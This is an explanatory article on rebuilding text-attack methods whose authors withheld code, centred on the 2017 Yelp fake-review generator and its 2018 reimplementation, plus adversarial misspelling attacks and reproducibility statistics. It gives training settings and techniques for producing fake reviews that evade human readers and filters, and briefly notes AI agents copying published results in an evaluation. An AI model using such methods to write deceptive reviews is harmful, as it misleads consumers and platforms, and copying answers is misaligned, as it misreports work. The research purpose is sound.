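# Reproducing published text-attack methods when the authors withhold their code for ethical reasons

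## Text attacks, withheld code and what counts as a reproduction

A text attack is a method that produces text meant to deceive readers or to make a language system fail. Computer scientists publish such attacks so that others can judge the danger and prepare for it. Some describe the method but withhold the code, the trained model or the generated text because they fear misuse. Other researchers who need the attack then have to rebuild it from the description. Whether the result counts as a reproduction depends on what the original researchers withheld and on which of several conflicting definitions one adopts.

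### Two families of attack

Some attacks generate deceptive text from scratch. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on Yelp restaurant reviews and used it to write new ones. One generated review includes the sentence "The service is always great and the food is always great." The sentence is harmless in itself, but passing it off as a customer's opinion is deceptive. To succeed, the fake reviews have to get past both human readers and the site's automatic filters.

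Other attacks slightly alter an existing text so that a classifier fails on it but a person still reads it the same way. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review that calls a film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment classifier labels the review positive, but swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" turns the label negative. Replacing a word with a synonym can have the same effect. The target model is the classifier or language model that an attack tries to fool, and the attack generator is the program or trained model that produces the attack text.

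Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, survey the second family using four components: a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and a set of constraints. In the misspelling attack, the goal is a changed label. The permitted changes are swapping, dropping or adding a letter, or replacing one with a letter from a neighbouring key. The search tries every permitted edit until one flips the label, and the constraints rule out changes to very common words, words of fewer than four letters, and the first and last letter of every word. Roth and colleagues observe that many published attacks differ from one another in a single component. Anyone who rebuilds an attack and gets one component wrong may therefore produce a different attack, possibly one already published.

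### Why other researchers need a working copy

Researchers most often reproduce a withheld method to compare it with their own. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) designed a review generator that keeps to the restaurant in question, and tested whether it deceived people better than the older generator of Yao and colleagues. They rebuilt the older method and showed reviews from both generators to the same kind of experienced reader, because the older paper's figures came from different readers and reviews. On average, 3.2 out of 4 of the new generator's reviews escaped detection, compared with 1.5 out of 4 of the old one's. A poor rebuild of the old generator would make the new one look better by comparison.

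Detectors need examples to learn from. The detector that Yao and colleagues proposed assumes that the review site already has some reviews from the attacker's model. Examples from another generator may not be enough. Juuti and colleagues generated fake reviews that classifiers trained on earlier kinds failed to detect.

Researchers need an attack to measure how well a defence works. In the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, one well-chosen character edit lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and placing a word-recognition model in front of the classifier raised it to 75%. Without the accuracy under attack for comparison, the 75% would look like a loss. Pruthi and colleagues released their code, so others can test rival defences against the same attack. When authors withhold their code, defenders lose time reimplementing the attack, and Lent, Galinkin and colleagues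 (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, warn that malicious actors may benefit from the delay.

Researchers also rebuild attacks whose code is public. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complained that each attack had its own code repository, so they wrote *TextAttack*, a common toolkit that implements 16 attacks from the literature. The four-component scheme comes from their work.

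### What authors can keep back

"Withheld code" loosely covers several things that authors can release or withhold separately. These include the program that trains and runs the attack generator, the trained weights (the numbers the program learned), the training data, the generated outputs and, where the attack works by instructing a language model, the prompts.

How much a team can reproduce depends on what is missing. A team with the code and the data but no weights can retrain the generator, though this takes computing time. A team with the weights and a way to run them can generate as much text as it likes, even without knowing how the authors arrived at the model. A team with only the generated outputs can train a detector but cannot test how the attack behaves under other settings. Missing prompts can be the most serious gap, since the wording may be most of the method in a prompt-based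 attack. Even an apparent release needs checking. When Lent and colleagues classified papers for their survey, they had to set up a separate category for links that were broken or led to a repository with no scripts.

A paper with withheld code normally still discloses a good deal. Yao and colleagues, for instance, print the type and size of their network, the main training settings, the public source of their reviews, pseudocode and a selection of generated samples. An exact recreation requires more. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, list the code and data, full details of the algorithms, parameter settings, software and dataset versions, initialisation, random seeds, the run-time environment and the hardware. They add that results often depend on details that look trivial, such as how a program treats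 ties, rare words or capital letters. Researchers tend to discover this when they rebuild a system from an incomplete description and try a range of values for whatever the paper omits.

### Rerunning, reimplementing, testing the claim another way

A second team can check a published result by rerunning the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, or testing the same claim by another method, which psychologists call conceptual replication. *Stay On-Topic* does the last two. It reimplements an older generator, and it introduces a new one that works on a different principle and also fools readers, which is further evidence for the broader claim that machines can write convincing reviews.

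Researchers do not agree on what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed usage across the sciences and found that some authors treat the words as synonyms, while two other groups use them in opposite senses. In the older convention, which goes back to geophysicists at Stanford in the early 1990s, reproducing a result means recomputing it from the authors' data and code, and replicating it means reaching the same finding with new data. Barba traces the reversed usage to a 2009 workshop paper by Drummond, who offered little justification for it.

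The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has used the two terms both ways. Its badges for published articles at first used "replicated" for results that an independent group obtained with the authors' own artifacts, such as code and data, and "reproduced" for results obtained with artifacts the group had developed itself. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data and code, and "replicability" for work with new data. A fourth scheme sorts studies in a grid by whether the code and data are the same or different. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding how people can change an algorithm's decision about them, still uses that scheme.

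| What the second team does | ACM until 2020 | ACM since 2020 | Code-and-data grid | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on the original data | replicated | reproduced | reproducible | reproducible |
| Writes new code, uses the original data | reproduced | replicated | robust | neither term fits |
| Writes new code, uses new data | reproduced | replicated | generalisable | replicable |

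The middle row describes the usual situation of someone rebuilding a withheld attack, and the schemes agree least about it. Under the current ACM definition, "reproducing" an attack requires the authors' artifacts, yet Juuti and colleagues use that verb for their rebuild.

Barba advises defining the words every time. From here on, *reproduction* means any attempt to obtain a reported result again. A *rerun* uses the authors' code. A *reimplementation* uses new code written from the paper's description, without the authors' code. The *reproduction gap* is the reproduced result minus the reported one, in percentage points, so a reported 60% and a reproduced 52% give a gap of −8. *Matched settings* means the same data, target model, parameters and scoring as in the original experiment, as far as anyone knows them.

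*Replicability or reproducibility?*, an article on computational neuroscience, puts writing new code from a description on the same level as conceptual replication. For text attacks, it seems better to distinguish the two. When a reimplementation falls short of the published figure, the original claim may be wrong or the new code may be faulty, and the result alone is not enough to determine which. A conceptual replication tests the claim with a different method, so a failure is evidence about how widely the claim holds, not about whether the original measurement was correct.

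A reproduction can't be expected to match the original score exactly. Belz and colleagues collected 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores from studies that tried to keep conditions the same, by rerunning or recreating the system. Only 77 pairs, or 15%, were identical (they report 14.03%, which matches dividing by 549, a total that includes 36 attempts that yielded no score). Of the rest, 59% came out worse than the original, and about a quarter of the differences exceeded 5% of the original score. Researchers also don't agree on how large a difference counts as a failure. Four teams reproduced one essay-scoring system and reported similarly large deviations, but only one called its attempt a failure. Belz and colleagues prefer the definition used in metrology, the science of measurement, in which reproducibility is the degree to which repeated measurements agree under stated conditions.

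Some evidence suggests that a written description can be enough to reproduce a result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the original data and a methods description from each of 48 social-science papers, but neither code nor results. The best agent's regression coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values more than 80% of the time, and most errors came from gaps in the papers' own descriptions. The conditions were favourable because human checkers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible. The results were hidden because agents in early versions of the set-up often copied the published numbers. People rebuilding an attack are unlikely to do that, but they can see the published number as they work.

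### Next-character models and temperature

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or character, given the text so far. Yao and colleagues trained a model that works with characters. During training, such a model reads text one character at a time, predicts the next one, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its prediction and the character that actually follows. To generate a review, the trained model begins with a start marker and assigns a probability to every character in its alphabet. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, feeds it back into the model, and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

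The network's raw output is a score for each character. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature, a setting that the user chooses at this point, controls how far apart they lie. If \(o_k\) is the score of character \(k\) and \(T\) the temperature, then

\[
P(k) = \frac{e^{o_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/T}}.
\]

Suppose only three characters are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the lower temperature makes the top character more likely and the other two less likely.

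The difference adds up over a whole text. Yelp reviews in the training data of Yao and colleagues average 483 characters. If each character involved the same three-way choice, the least likely option would turn up about 43 times per review at temperature 1 and about 8 times at temperature 0.5. Low temperatures therefore give safe, repetitive prose like the sentence about the service and the food, while higher ones give more varied text with more misspellings and incoherence. Two teams that use identical weights but different temperatures have, in practice, different attack generators.

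### The measures

Precision and recall describe how well a detector, human or automatic, picks out fakes. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fake, and recall is the share of all fakes that the detector flags. Imagine 100 reviews of which 20 are fake. A filter flags 10, and 8 of those are fake. Its precision is 80% and its recall 40%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two,

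\[
F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},
\]

here 0.53. For the attacker low values are good news. The detector of Yao and colleagues had an F-score of 0.80 after training with 1,000 generated reviews and 0.98 with 120,000.

Some papers average the F-score for spotting fakes with the F-score for recognising genuine items, and the result is hard to interpret without the score for random guessing. With one fake for every six genuine reviews, a reader who tosses a coin scores 0.22 on the fakes and 0.63 on the genuine ones, an average of about 0.43. Juuti and colleagues give 42% for random guessing in their test and 47% for real readers faced with their best fakes, so the readers were close to guessing.

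Attack success rate is the share of test items on which an attack is judged to have succeeded, and it depends on which items are counted. When Pruthi and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, the attack turned 44.5% of all items from right to wrong. That is 49.3% of the items the classifier had originally classified correctly. If every misclassified item counts, including those the classifier would have missed anyway, the rate is 54.2%. A reimplementer who counts items differently from the original paper can therefore get a result several points away from the published one, even with a perfect copy of the attack. The rate also depends on the evaluator, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. Checking a sentiment label is trivial, but deciding whether free text from a chat model counts as a success takes judgement.

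Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each piece of the text:

\[
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).
\]

A model that gives every correct character a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Perplexities per character and per word are not comparable. The five-star reviews on which Yao and colleagues trained their model contain 304 million characters and 57 million words, or 5.3 characters per word. At that ratio, a perplexity of 3 per character corresponds to roughly 350 per word.

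## A case in detail: rebuilding the 2017 fake-review generator

Juuti and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland and Waseda University in Japan, needed the older generator that Yao and colleagues had built at the University of Chicago. They asked the Chicago group for the trained model or a set of its reviews, but report that the group "were not able to share" either. Juuti and colleagues therefore reimplemented the generator from the published paper and e-mails with its authors, and used this copy in place of the original in their comparisons. The first version of their paper appeared in May 2018, about six months after Yao and colleagues had presented the original at a conference.

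Neither team explains the refusal, and the 2017 paper contains no statement about releasing code. Fear of misuse would be a natural motive, since Yao and colleagues warn that the same technique could produce fake news and make fake social-media accounts look genuine. A data licence, a university rule or plans for further work could also have been the reason. The case is therefore weak evidence on why authors withhold code, though it is good evidence on what happens when outsiders have to rebuild an attack.

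### The original recipe and the copy

The Chicago method has two stages. A network first learns to write restaurant reviews, and a separate program then swaps words in its output to suit a particular restaurant.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which can carry information across long stretches of text, with two layers of 1,024 units each. Yao and colleagues trained it on 617,000 five-star reviews of 27,000 restaurants from a collection that Yelp publishes for researchers. They used batches of 256 and trained for 20 epochs, or full passes through the reviews. They started the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, at 0.002 and halved it whenever the error had risen for five batches in a row. Training took about 72 hours.

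The network receives no information about the restaurant under review, so its review of an Italian restaurant may praise the sushi. The word-swapping program replaces food words in the generated text with food words from real reviews of the target restaurant or similar restaurants. A noun counts as a food word if its similarity to "food" exceeds 0.2 in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The program replaced at least one word in 98.4% of the reviews.

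| | Original, as Yao and colleagues describe it | Copy, as Juuti and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | unnamed | torch-RNN, the same as the original's |
| Graphics card | Nvidia TITAN X | GeForce GTX |
| Training reviews | 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp | restaurant reviews from Yelp, ratings unstated |
| Characters | ASCII only, no extra white space | ASCII only |
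| Network | 2 layers of 1,024 units | layer width unstated |
| Epochs | 20 | unstated |
| Training time | about 72 hours | about 72 hours |
| Temperature | ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0 | unstated |
| Word swapping | food nouns, similarity threshold 0.2 | noun replacement |

Juuti and colleagues presumably took any setting they leave out from the 2017 paper. That is a reasonable guess for the layer width and the number of epochs, because Yao and colleagues give a single value for each. It does not help with the temperature, because Yao and colleagues generated reviews at ten temperatures and showed human readers the results of five. Readers caught more of the fakes written at low temperatures, so a copy sampled at 0.3 would be easier to spot than one sampled at 0.7. The guess also leaves unclear which ratings the copy was trained on. Yao and colleagues report their results for the five-star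 model, but they also trained models on one-star and three-star reviews and print samples from them.

The choice of ratings affects how many training passes fit into a given time, as well as the tone of the output. Twenty passes through 304 million characters in 72 hours amount to about 23,000 characters a second. Aalto University's press release about the 2018 work, *You can't tell whether an online restaurant review is fake*, puts the Chicago method's training material at three million restaurant ratings, nearly five times the number in the 2017 paper. This may be a loose description of Yelp's whole collection, or it may reflect what the rebuilders used. If they did train on three million reviews of similar length at the same speed, 72 hours would have allowed only about four passes. The network would also have learned from both angry and glowing reviews, with no input specifying which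 kind to write.

The e-mails filled some gaps. Yao and colleagues do not name their software framework, but Juuti and colleagues say they used the same one, so they probably learned of it from the e-mails. A third team with only the two papers now knows the framework but not what else the e-mails contained.

A less obvious gap is the WordNet similarity measure behind the threshold of 0.2. Yao and colleagues cite a software package that offers several measures, which use different scales, and do not specify which they chose. The choice determines which nouns count as food. It also affects the replacements, because the program draws each new word at random, with probabilities from a softmax over the similarity scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect match is at most 2.7 times as likely as a word with no similarity. The program will therefore often choose a poor substitute over a good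 one, and a copy that uses another measure will make different mistakes. Readers may well recognise fakes by such mistakes.

Yao and colleagues also used their own judgement during training. They tried several configurations and read samples of the output to check that the network had learned neither too little nor too much. Their paper gives the configuration they chose, but no final training error for a second team to aim for.

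### Checking the copy without human readers

Yao and colleagues published other results that could be used to test a copy. For instance, they ran a plagiarism checker on reviews generated at temperature 1.0 and found that a threshold that lets through 95% of real reviews also lets through 96% of the generated ones. They also reported their detector's F-scores. A second team could repeat either test on its own copy and report the reproduction gap, but Juuti and colleagues do not report one for any of the original measurements.

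One of their experiments is a partial check on the copy, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained a classifier on the copy's reviews, using short sequences of characters (n-grams), to find out whether the new generator's reviews resembled the old kind. Yao and colleagues had argued that a network of limited size cannot store everything about how real reviews combine characters, and that this loss leaves a statistical trace in the generated text. If a classifier can separate the copy's reviews from genuine ones by character patterns alone, the copy leaves such a trace. But a badly trained character network would leave one too, and probably a stronger one. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the rebuilders made the right kind of generator, but not that theirs was as good as the one in Chicago.

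Perplexity would have been a more direct test. Juuti and colleagues report a perplexity of 25 for their new generator and 90 for the Chicago model, a figure its authors had given them privately. Whether the new model predicts reviews far better, as these figures suggest, depends on what each one measures.

The 90 cannot be a perplexity per character. There are 95 printable ASCII characters, so a program that guesses among them with equal probability already has a perplexity of 95. One that knows only how often each character occurs in English does much better, at somewhere around 20. A network with a perplexity of 90 per character would write gibberish, and the samples that Yao and colleagues print are fluent. Read as a perplexity per word, the 90 makes sense. At the training reviews' 5.33 characters per word, it comes to

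\[
90^{1/5.33} \approx 2.3
\]

per character. At each step the network would then be about as uncertain as someone choosing between two or three equally likely characters, which is plausible for a model that spells well and writes short, conventional sentences.

The new generator also works with words, so the two figures probably share a unit. They are still hard to compare. The file name of the new model includes "ppl_25.68", and the model reads lower-cased text from which the researchers had dropped the rare words. Both steps remove difficult predictions. Suppose that a model has a perplexity of 25 on common words, that one word in twenty is rare, and that the model would give each rare word a probability of 1 in 10,000. Counting the rare words as well gives

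\[
\exp(0.95 \ln 25 + 0.05 \ln 10{,}000) \approx 34.
\]

The new generator also has more information to work from. Juuti and colleagues adapted a machine-translation system to "translate" a short description, such as the restaurant's name, type of food and rating, into a review. A model can predict words more easily when it has been given the subject in advance, whereas the Chicago network is given only a start marker. Part of the gap between 90 and 25 therefore comes from how the researchers prepared the text and part from the extra information, and the published figures are not enough to work out how much remains.

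Both figures also leave out the copy. The rebuilders could have measured its perplexity on five-star reviews, and a value close to 90 per word would have been good evidence that their training had gone about as well as the original. This would have taken little work, since they had the copy and a collection of Yelp reviews to test it on, though they would have needed to ask the Chicago group which reviews the 90 referred to.

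### What human readers caught

Yao and colleagues tested their generator on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a restaurant's name, its description and 20 reviews, zero to five of them fake, and marked the ones that seemed fake. The 600 surveys covered 40 restaurants at five temperatures, with three workers for each combination. The researchers discarded six surveys because the workers had failed to mark a string of random characters. The generator did best at temperature 0.7, where workers caught 16.2% of the fakes, and 40.6% of the reviews they marked were fake.

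In a different kind of test, Juuti and colleagues trained 20 readers, told them that 4 of 30 reviews came from a machine, and used only reviews of 10 to 50 words. These readers caught 61% of the copy's reviews and 20% of the new generator's. In a separate study, also on Mechanical Turk, workers had caught 40.4% of the reviews from the same version of the new generator.

| Readers | Generator | Share of fakes caught |
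|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2017 | original, temperature 0.7 | 16.2% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2018 | new generator | 40.4% |
| 20 trained readers, 2018 | new generator | 20% |
| 20 trained readers, 2018 | copy | 61% |

The difference between the 61% and the 16.2% does not show that the copy was much worse than the original, because the two studies differ in nearly everything besides the generator. The 2018 readers had training and knew how many fakes to look for, which should make detection easier. They also read shorter texts, since the reviews on which the Chicago network trained average 92 words, and short texts probably make detection harder. The temperature may have differed too.

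The results for the new generator indicate how much study design matters. Untrained workers caught twice as many of its fake reviews as trained readers did, although the same model produced the reviews in both 2018 studies. The workers scored close to random guessing, so they were not better at the task. A reader who tosses a coin over every review catches half of the fakes but also labels half of the genuine reviews as fake. A reader who picks 4 reviews out of 30 at random catches only 13% of the fakes. The share of fakes caught therefore depends heavily on how readily readers call a review fake.

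The Chicago workers marked very few reviews as fake. A survey contained 2.5 fakes on average, so at the best setting a worker caught about 0.4 of them. Precision was 40.6%, which implies that a worker marked about one review per survey and wrongly marked about 0.6 of the 17.5 genuine reviews. The workers thus marked about 16% of the fakes and only 3.4% of the genuine reviews, so they could tell the two apart to some degree.

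Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability from their willingness to say yes. In its simplest form the theory assumes that each review arouses a certain amount of suspicion, that the amounts follow a normal curve for genuine reviews and another, equally wide, for fakes, and that a reader marks every review above some threshold. The distance between the two curves measures ability:

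\[
d' = z(H) - z(F),
\]

where \(H\) is the share of fakes that readers mark, \(F\) is the share of genuine reviews that they mark, and \(z\) converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the Chicago workers this gives \(-0.99 - (-1.83) = 0.84\).

Suppose that readers with the same ability knew that 4 of the 30 reviews were fake and lowered their threshold until they marked four. With \(d' = 0.84\), they would mark about 10% of the genuine reviews and about 33% of the fakes. Knowing the number of fakes could therefore double the share caught, from a sixth to a third. This estimate is rough because it pools workers who may have differed a good deal and uses the expected number of fakes per survey. It also leaves the large gap between 33% and 61% unexplained. Better-prepared readers, a weaker copy, or both could account for the gap, but the published data are not enough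 to separate the two effects.

Juuti and colleagues already had a study on Mechanical Turk for variants of their own generator, and they could have tested the copy there too, with the same instructions and the same mix of real and fake reviews as in 2017. A catch rate near 16% would have been good evidence that the copy was faithful, while a much higher rate would have cast doubt on it. Trained readers could also have judged the samples that Yao and colleagues print in their paper, although there are too few to give a precise rate.

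### Does the new generator beat the old one?

Juuti and colleagues tested the copy and the new generator under the same conditions, so differences between the 2017 and 2018 readers do not affect the comparison within the 2018 study. The new generator fooled readers more often than the copy did, and the difference between 20% and 61% was statistically significant at the 1% level. The panel had only twenty readers, but the effect is large.

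It might have beaten the original by less. The two would have tied only if the trained readers had caught about 20% of the original's reviews, compared with 61% of the copy's, and the copy would have to be very poor to explain that gap. The calculation above also suggests that readers with no more ability than the Chicago workers would catch about a third of the original's reviews if they marked four in thirty. Training should raise that share, although the shorter reviews might lower it.

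The original's design is another reason to expect the new generator to do better. In their poster for the 2018 work, Juuti and colleagues attribute the old method's weakness to its failure to keep to the context. The 2017 paper is enough to confirm this failure. The Chicago network receives no information about which restaurant it is reviewing, and the word-swapping program changes only food words, so even a perfect copy would leave a wrong city or type of establishment in the text.

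The new generator is therefore probably better at deceiving readers, but the size of its lead is much less certain. The 41-point difference between 61% and 20% is its lead over one reimplementation at an unstated temperature, and should not be treated as its lead over the model that Yao and colleagues trained. A poor choice of temperature alone could have widened the difference, because the Chicago workers found repetitive, low-temperature reviews easier to recognise than reviews with small spelling or grammar mistakes.

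### How later work treated the copy

Juuti and colleagues describe their reimplementation in the paper, but later accounts blurred the distinction between the copy and the original. The poster labels the copy's reviews "LSTM-Fakes" and cites Yao and colleagues, as though the Chicago model had written them. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of deceptive text co-written by Asokan, who worked on the reimplementation, attributes the result to "Yao et al.'s method" without mentioning the reimplementation, so a reader who knows only the survey would assume that someone had tested the original.

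*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* also gives different numbers. It reports that 3.5 of 4 reviews from the new generator escape detection and 0.8 of 4 from the older method, while Juuti and colleagues reported 3.2 and 1.5. On the survey's figures, readers would have caught 80% of the older method's fakes instead of 61%. The 0.8 may come from confusing fakes caught with fakes missed, since the poster gives 0.8 as the average number of the *new* generator's reviews that readers detected. That would not explain the 3.5, which may come from an earlier version of the paper, as Juuti and colleagues revised it three times in under two months. The survey's figures make the old generator look weaker than the experiment on the copy did.

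Other researchers could in principle check the comparison. In a footnote, Juuti and colleagues offer their code to bona fide researchers, a form of gated access. Aalto University's project page for the work has a heading for source code but no text beneath it. If the offer includes their copy of the Chicago model, another team could rerun the 2018 experiment at several temperatures and find out how much of the difference depends on temperature, though they would still have no access to the original model.

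There is no sign that anyone developed the copy further. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 27 citations of the conference paper by Juuti and colleagues, but citing a paper does not require using its code. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) cite both generators and compare four others. Two are versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and two use a modified LSTM for which public code existed. They expect the modified LSTM to write better fake reviews than the Chicago network because other researchers had found it to be the better type of network, but they did not test it against the original or the copy.

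By then, public models had made the old generator less useful to both researchers and attackers. Adelani and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on Yelp reviews for five more days and used a second public model to discard reviews with the wrong sentiment. When 80 volunteers tried to pick the one real review out of four, they chose more or less at random. OpenAI was itself withholding the larger GPT-2 models at the time to prevent misuse, and it had not released the training code for the small ones. Adelani and colleagues found a working version of that code, written by someone else, on GitHub.

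## Choosing settings to match the published results

Anyone rebuilding an attack has to choose values for the settings that the paper omits. The published results can guide the choice, because a wrong setting often produces a score that differs from the published one. They can also be used to test the finished copy. A team should decide in advance which results to use for each purpose, because a result that guided the choice of settings is of little use as a test.

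### The procedure

The team starts by listing every parameter and noting whether the paper states its value, whether other evidence supports an inference, or whether the value is a guess. For the fake-review generator of 2017 the list would include these entries:

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 2 layers of 1,024 units | stated |
| Training passes, batch size, first learning rate | 20, 256, 0.002 | stated |
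| Temperature | 0.1 to 1.0 | stated for each result |
| Software framework | torch-RNN | inferred from the 2018 reconstruction |
| Characters per training sequence | the framework's default | guessed |
| Dropout | the framework's default | guessed |
| WordNet similarity measure | one of several in the cited package | guessed |
| Random seed | any | guessed |

The sequence length is the number of characters the network processes before each weight update. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

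The team then looks for evidence to replace its guesses. The best source is the authors, if they answer e-mails. The next best is the documentation for any toolkit the authors used, in the version current at the time, because authors often keep default settings without reporting them. A default is still only weak evidence, since the authors may have changed it and forgotten to mention it.

Next, the team keeps the stated values fixed and tunes the settings it is still guessing until the copy meets one reported figure. Finally, it compares the copy with a second reported figure not used in the tuning. It should write down beforehand which figure this will be and how large a reproduction gap would count as a failure.

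### Tuning the 2017 generator

Yao and colleagues tested whether existing methods could detect their generated reviews. They trained a classifier on reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged, which they treated as fake, and reviews that the filter had let through. The classifier used 77 features of writing style, such as average sentence length and the percentages of nouns and positive words. They tested it on 249,612 generated reviews mixed with 1,831,377 real ones, and repeated the test for each of ten temperatures.

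The classifier did worse as the temperature rose, because the style of the generated reviews moved closer to that of real ones. At temperature 1.0 its precision was 18.48% and its recall 58.37%. Yao and colleagues show the results for the other nine temperatures only in a graph, so anyone reproducing the method has to estimate those values from it.

To use these figures, the team needs copies of both the classifier and the generator, and either copy may be faulty. The team can use the two published figures to check the classifier separately. At a recall of 58.37%, it flagged about 145,700 generated reviews. If those made up 18.48% of everything it flagged, the total was about 788,000, which leaves some 643,000 real reviews, or 35% of them. The generator doesn't affect this share, because the classifier was trained only on Yelp's reviews. A rebuilt classifier should therefore flag about 35%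 of the real reviews, which the team can check before generating any text.

Once the classifier passes, the team can turn to the generator. Yao and colleagues report a recall of 58.37% at temperature 1.0. If the copy's reviews give a higher recall at that temperature, say 65%, it would be better to keep the temperature at 1.0 and vary the guessed settings, such as dropout. Raising the temperature to 1.05 or 1.1 would also lower recall, but a copy that needs a higher temperature to match the published figure probably differs from the original in some other way, and the change would only hide that difference. Tuning the temperature makes sense where a paper reports a result without stating the temperature.

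Precision doesn't provide a second test of the copy, because it follows from recall once the 35% is fixed. A copy with a recall of 65% would have a precision of 20.2%, whatever else was wrong with it.

Overlap with the training text is a better test. At temperature 1.0, 96% of the reviews generated by Yao and colleagues passed their plagiarism checker, and a reproduced model that had memorised too much would have a lower pass rate. They checked 10,000 reviews, so the sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points. However, a badly trained network that writes nonsense would also pass easily, because its output wouldn't match the training text.

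When Yao and colleagues retrained the style classifier on 120,000 of their own generated reviews and as many real ones, it reached an F-score of only 0.55 at temperature 1.0. A copy's reviews should be about as hard for the classifier to tell from real ones, although this test uses the same 77 features as the one used for tuning, so it is not fully independent. The word-swapping program changed 98.4% of reviews, so a rebuilder could also try each WordNet measure and discard those that give a very different share.

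### Why a match is weak evidence

Different combinations of settings can produce the same score. Suppose that recall depends on two unknown settings, \(x\) and \(y\). For small changes,

\[
\Delta \text{recall} \approx a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y ,
\]

and recall stays the same whenever \(a\,\Delta x = -b\,\Delta y\). An error in one setting can thus cancel an error in the other. A second measure, which changes by \(c\,\Delta x + d\,\Delta y\), rules out such combinations only if it responds to the two settings in different proportions, that is, if \(ad \neq bc\). Precision fails this condition in the example above because it moves in step with recall. With more unknown settings than independent figures, some wrong combinations will always fit.

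The 2017 experiments suggest how this could happen. The style classifier's recall falls as temperature rises. Yao and colleagues also found that their own detector, which works on character patterns, became less accurate as they enlarged the attacker's network. Its F-score dropped by 3.95% when they doubled the network from 128 to 256 units and by 2.70% when they doubled it from 1,024 to 2,048. If network size affects the style classifier in the same direction, a network that is too small, run at too high a temperature, could still match the published recall.

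A rather different experiment can closely match a published score. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects eight scores for one version of the essay-scoring system that four teams had reproduced. The original score was 0.726. Three teams ran the original code on the original test data, each on its own computers, and got 0.680. One of these teams also rewrote the program in another programming language, tested it on different inputs, and got 0.732. Judged by the score alone, the rewritten program looks more faithful than the original code. One of the other reruns scored 0.722 when the team used a packaged copy of the software environment, so the low scores probably came from software versions.

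Tuning the settings to match the published figure further weakens a match as evidence that the copy is faithful. Suppose a faithful copy would land within two points of the published figure 80% of the time and an unfaithful one 10% of the time. An untuned match then multiplies the odds that the copy is faithful by eight. If the team adjusts the settings until the number fits, both kinds of copy will match nearly every time, so a match hardly changes the odds. Refining only the copies that score too low will also raise the team's average score relative to the published figures. A failure to match after tuning is more informative, because if no plausible value of the guessed settings reaches the published figure, either the team has misunderstood something else or the figure is wrong.

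### How close is close enough?

A published success rate is an estimate from a limited number of test items. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a rate \(\hat p\) measured on \(n\) items, with \(z = 1.96\):

\[
\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .
\]

For an attack that succeeds on 40 of 50 items, a reported 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If a copy succeeds on 35 of 50, or 70%, its interval runs from 56% to 81%. The reproduction gap is −10 points, with a 95% interval from about −27 to +7, so the copy may be much weaker than the original or slightly stronger. Each experiment would need about 290 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70%.

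If both experiments used the same 50 items, comparing the results item by item would be more sensitive. This requires the original outcome for every item, which authors who withhold their outputs often withhold too. Even with those outcomes, 50 items may be too few. If the copy failed on five items where the original succeeded, and succeeded on none where the original failed, an exact test would give a 6% probability of a split at least this uneven between equally strong attacks.

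To claim that its copy is within five points of the original, a team needs a confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely between −5 and +5. Finding no statistically significant gap is not enough. At a success rate of 80%, this interval requires about 490 items in each experiment, even if the two measured rates are identical. Many attack papers test too few items to support such a claim, however good the copy is.

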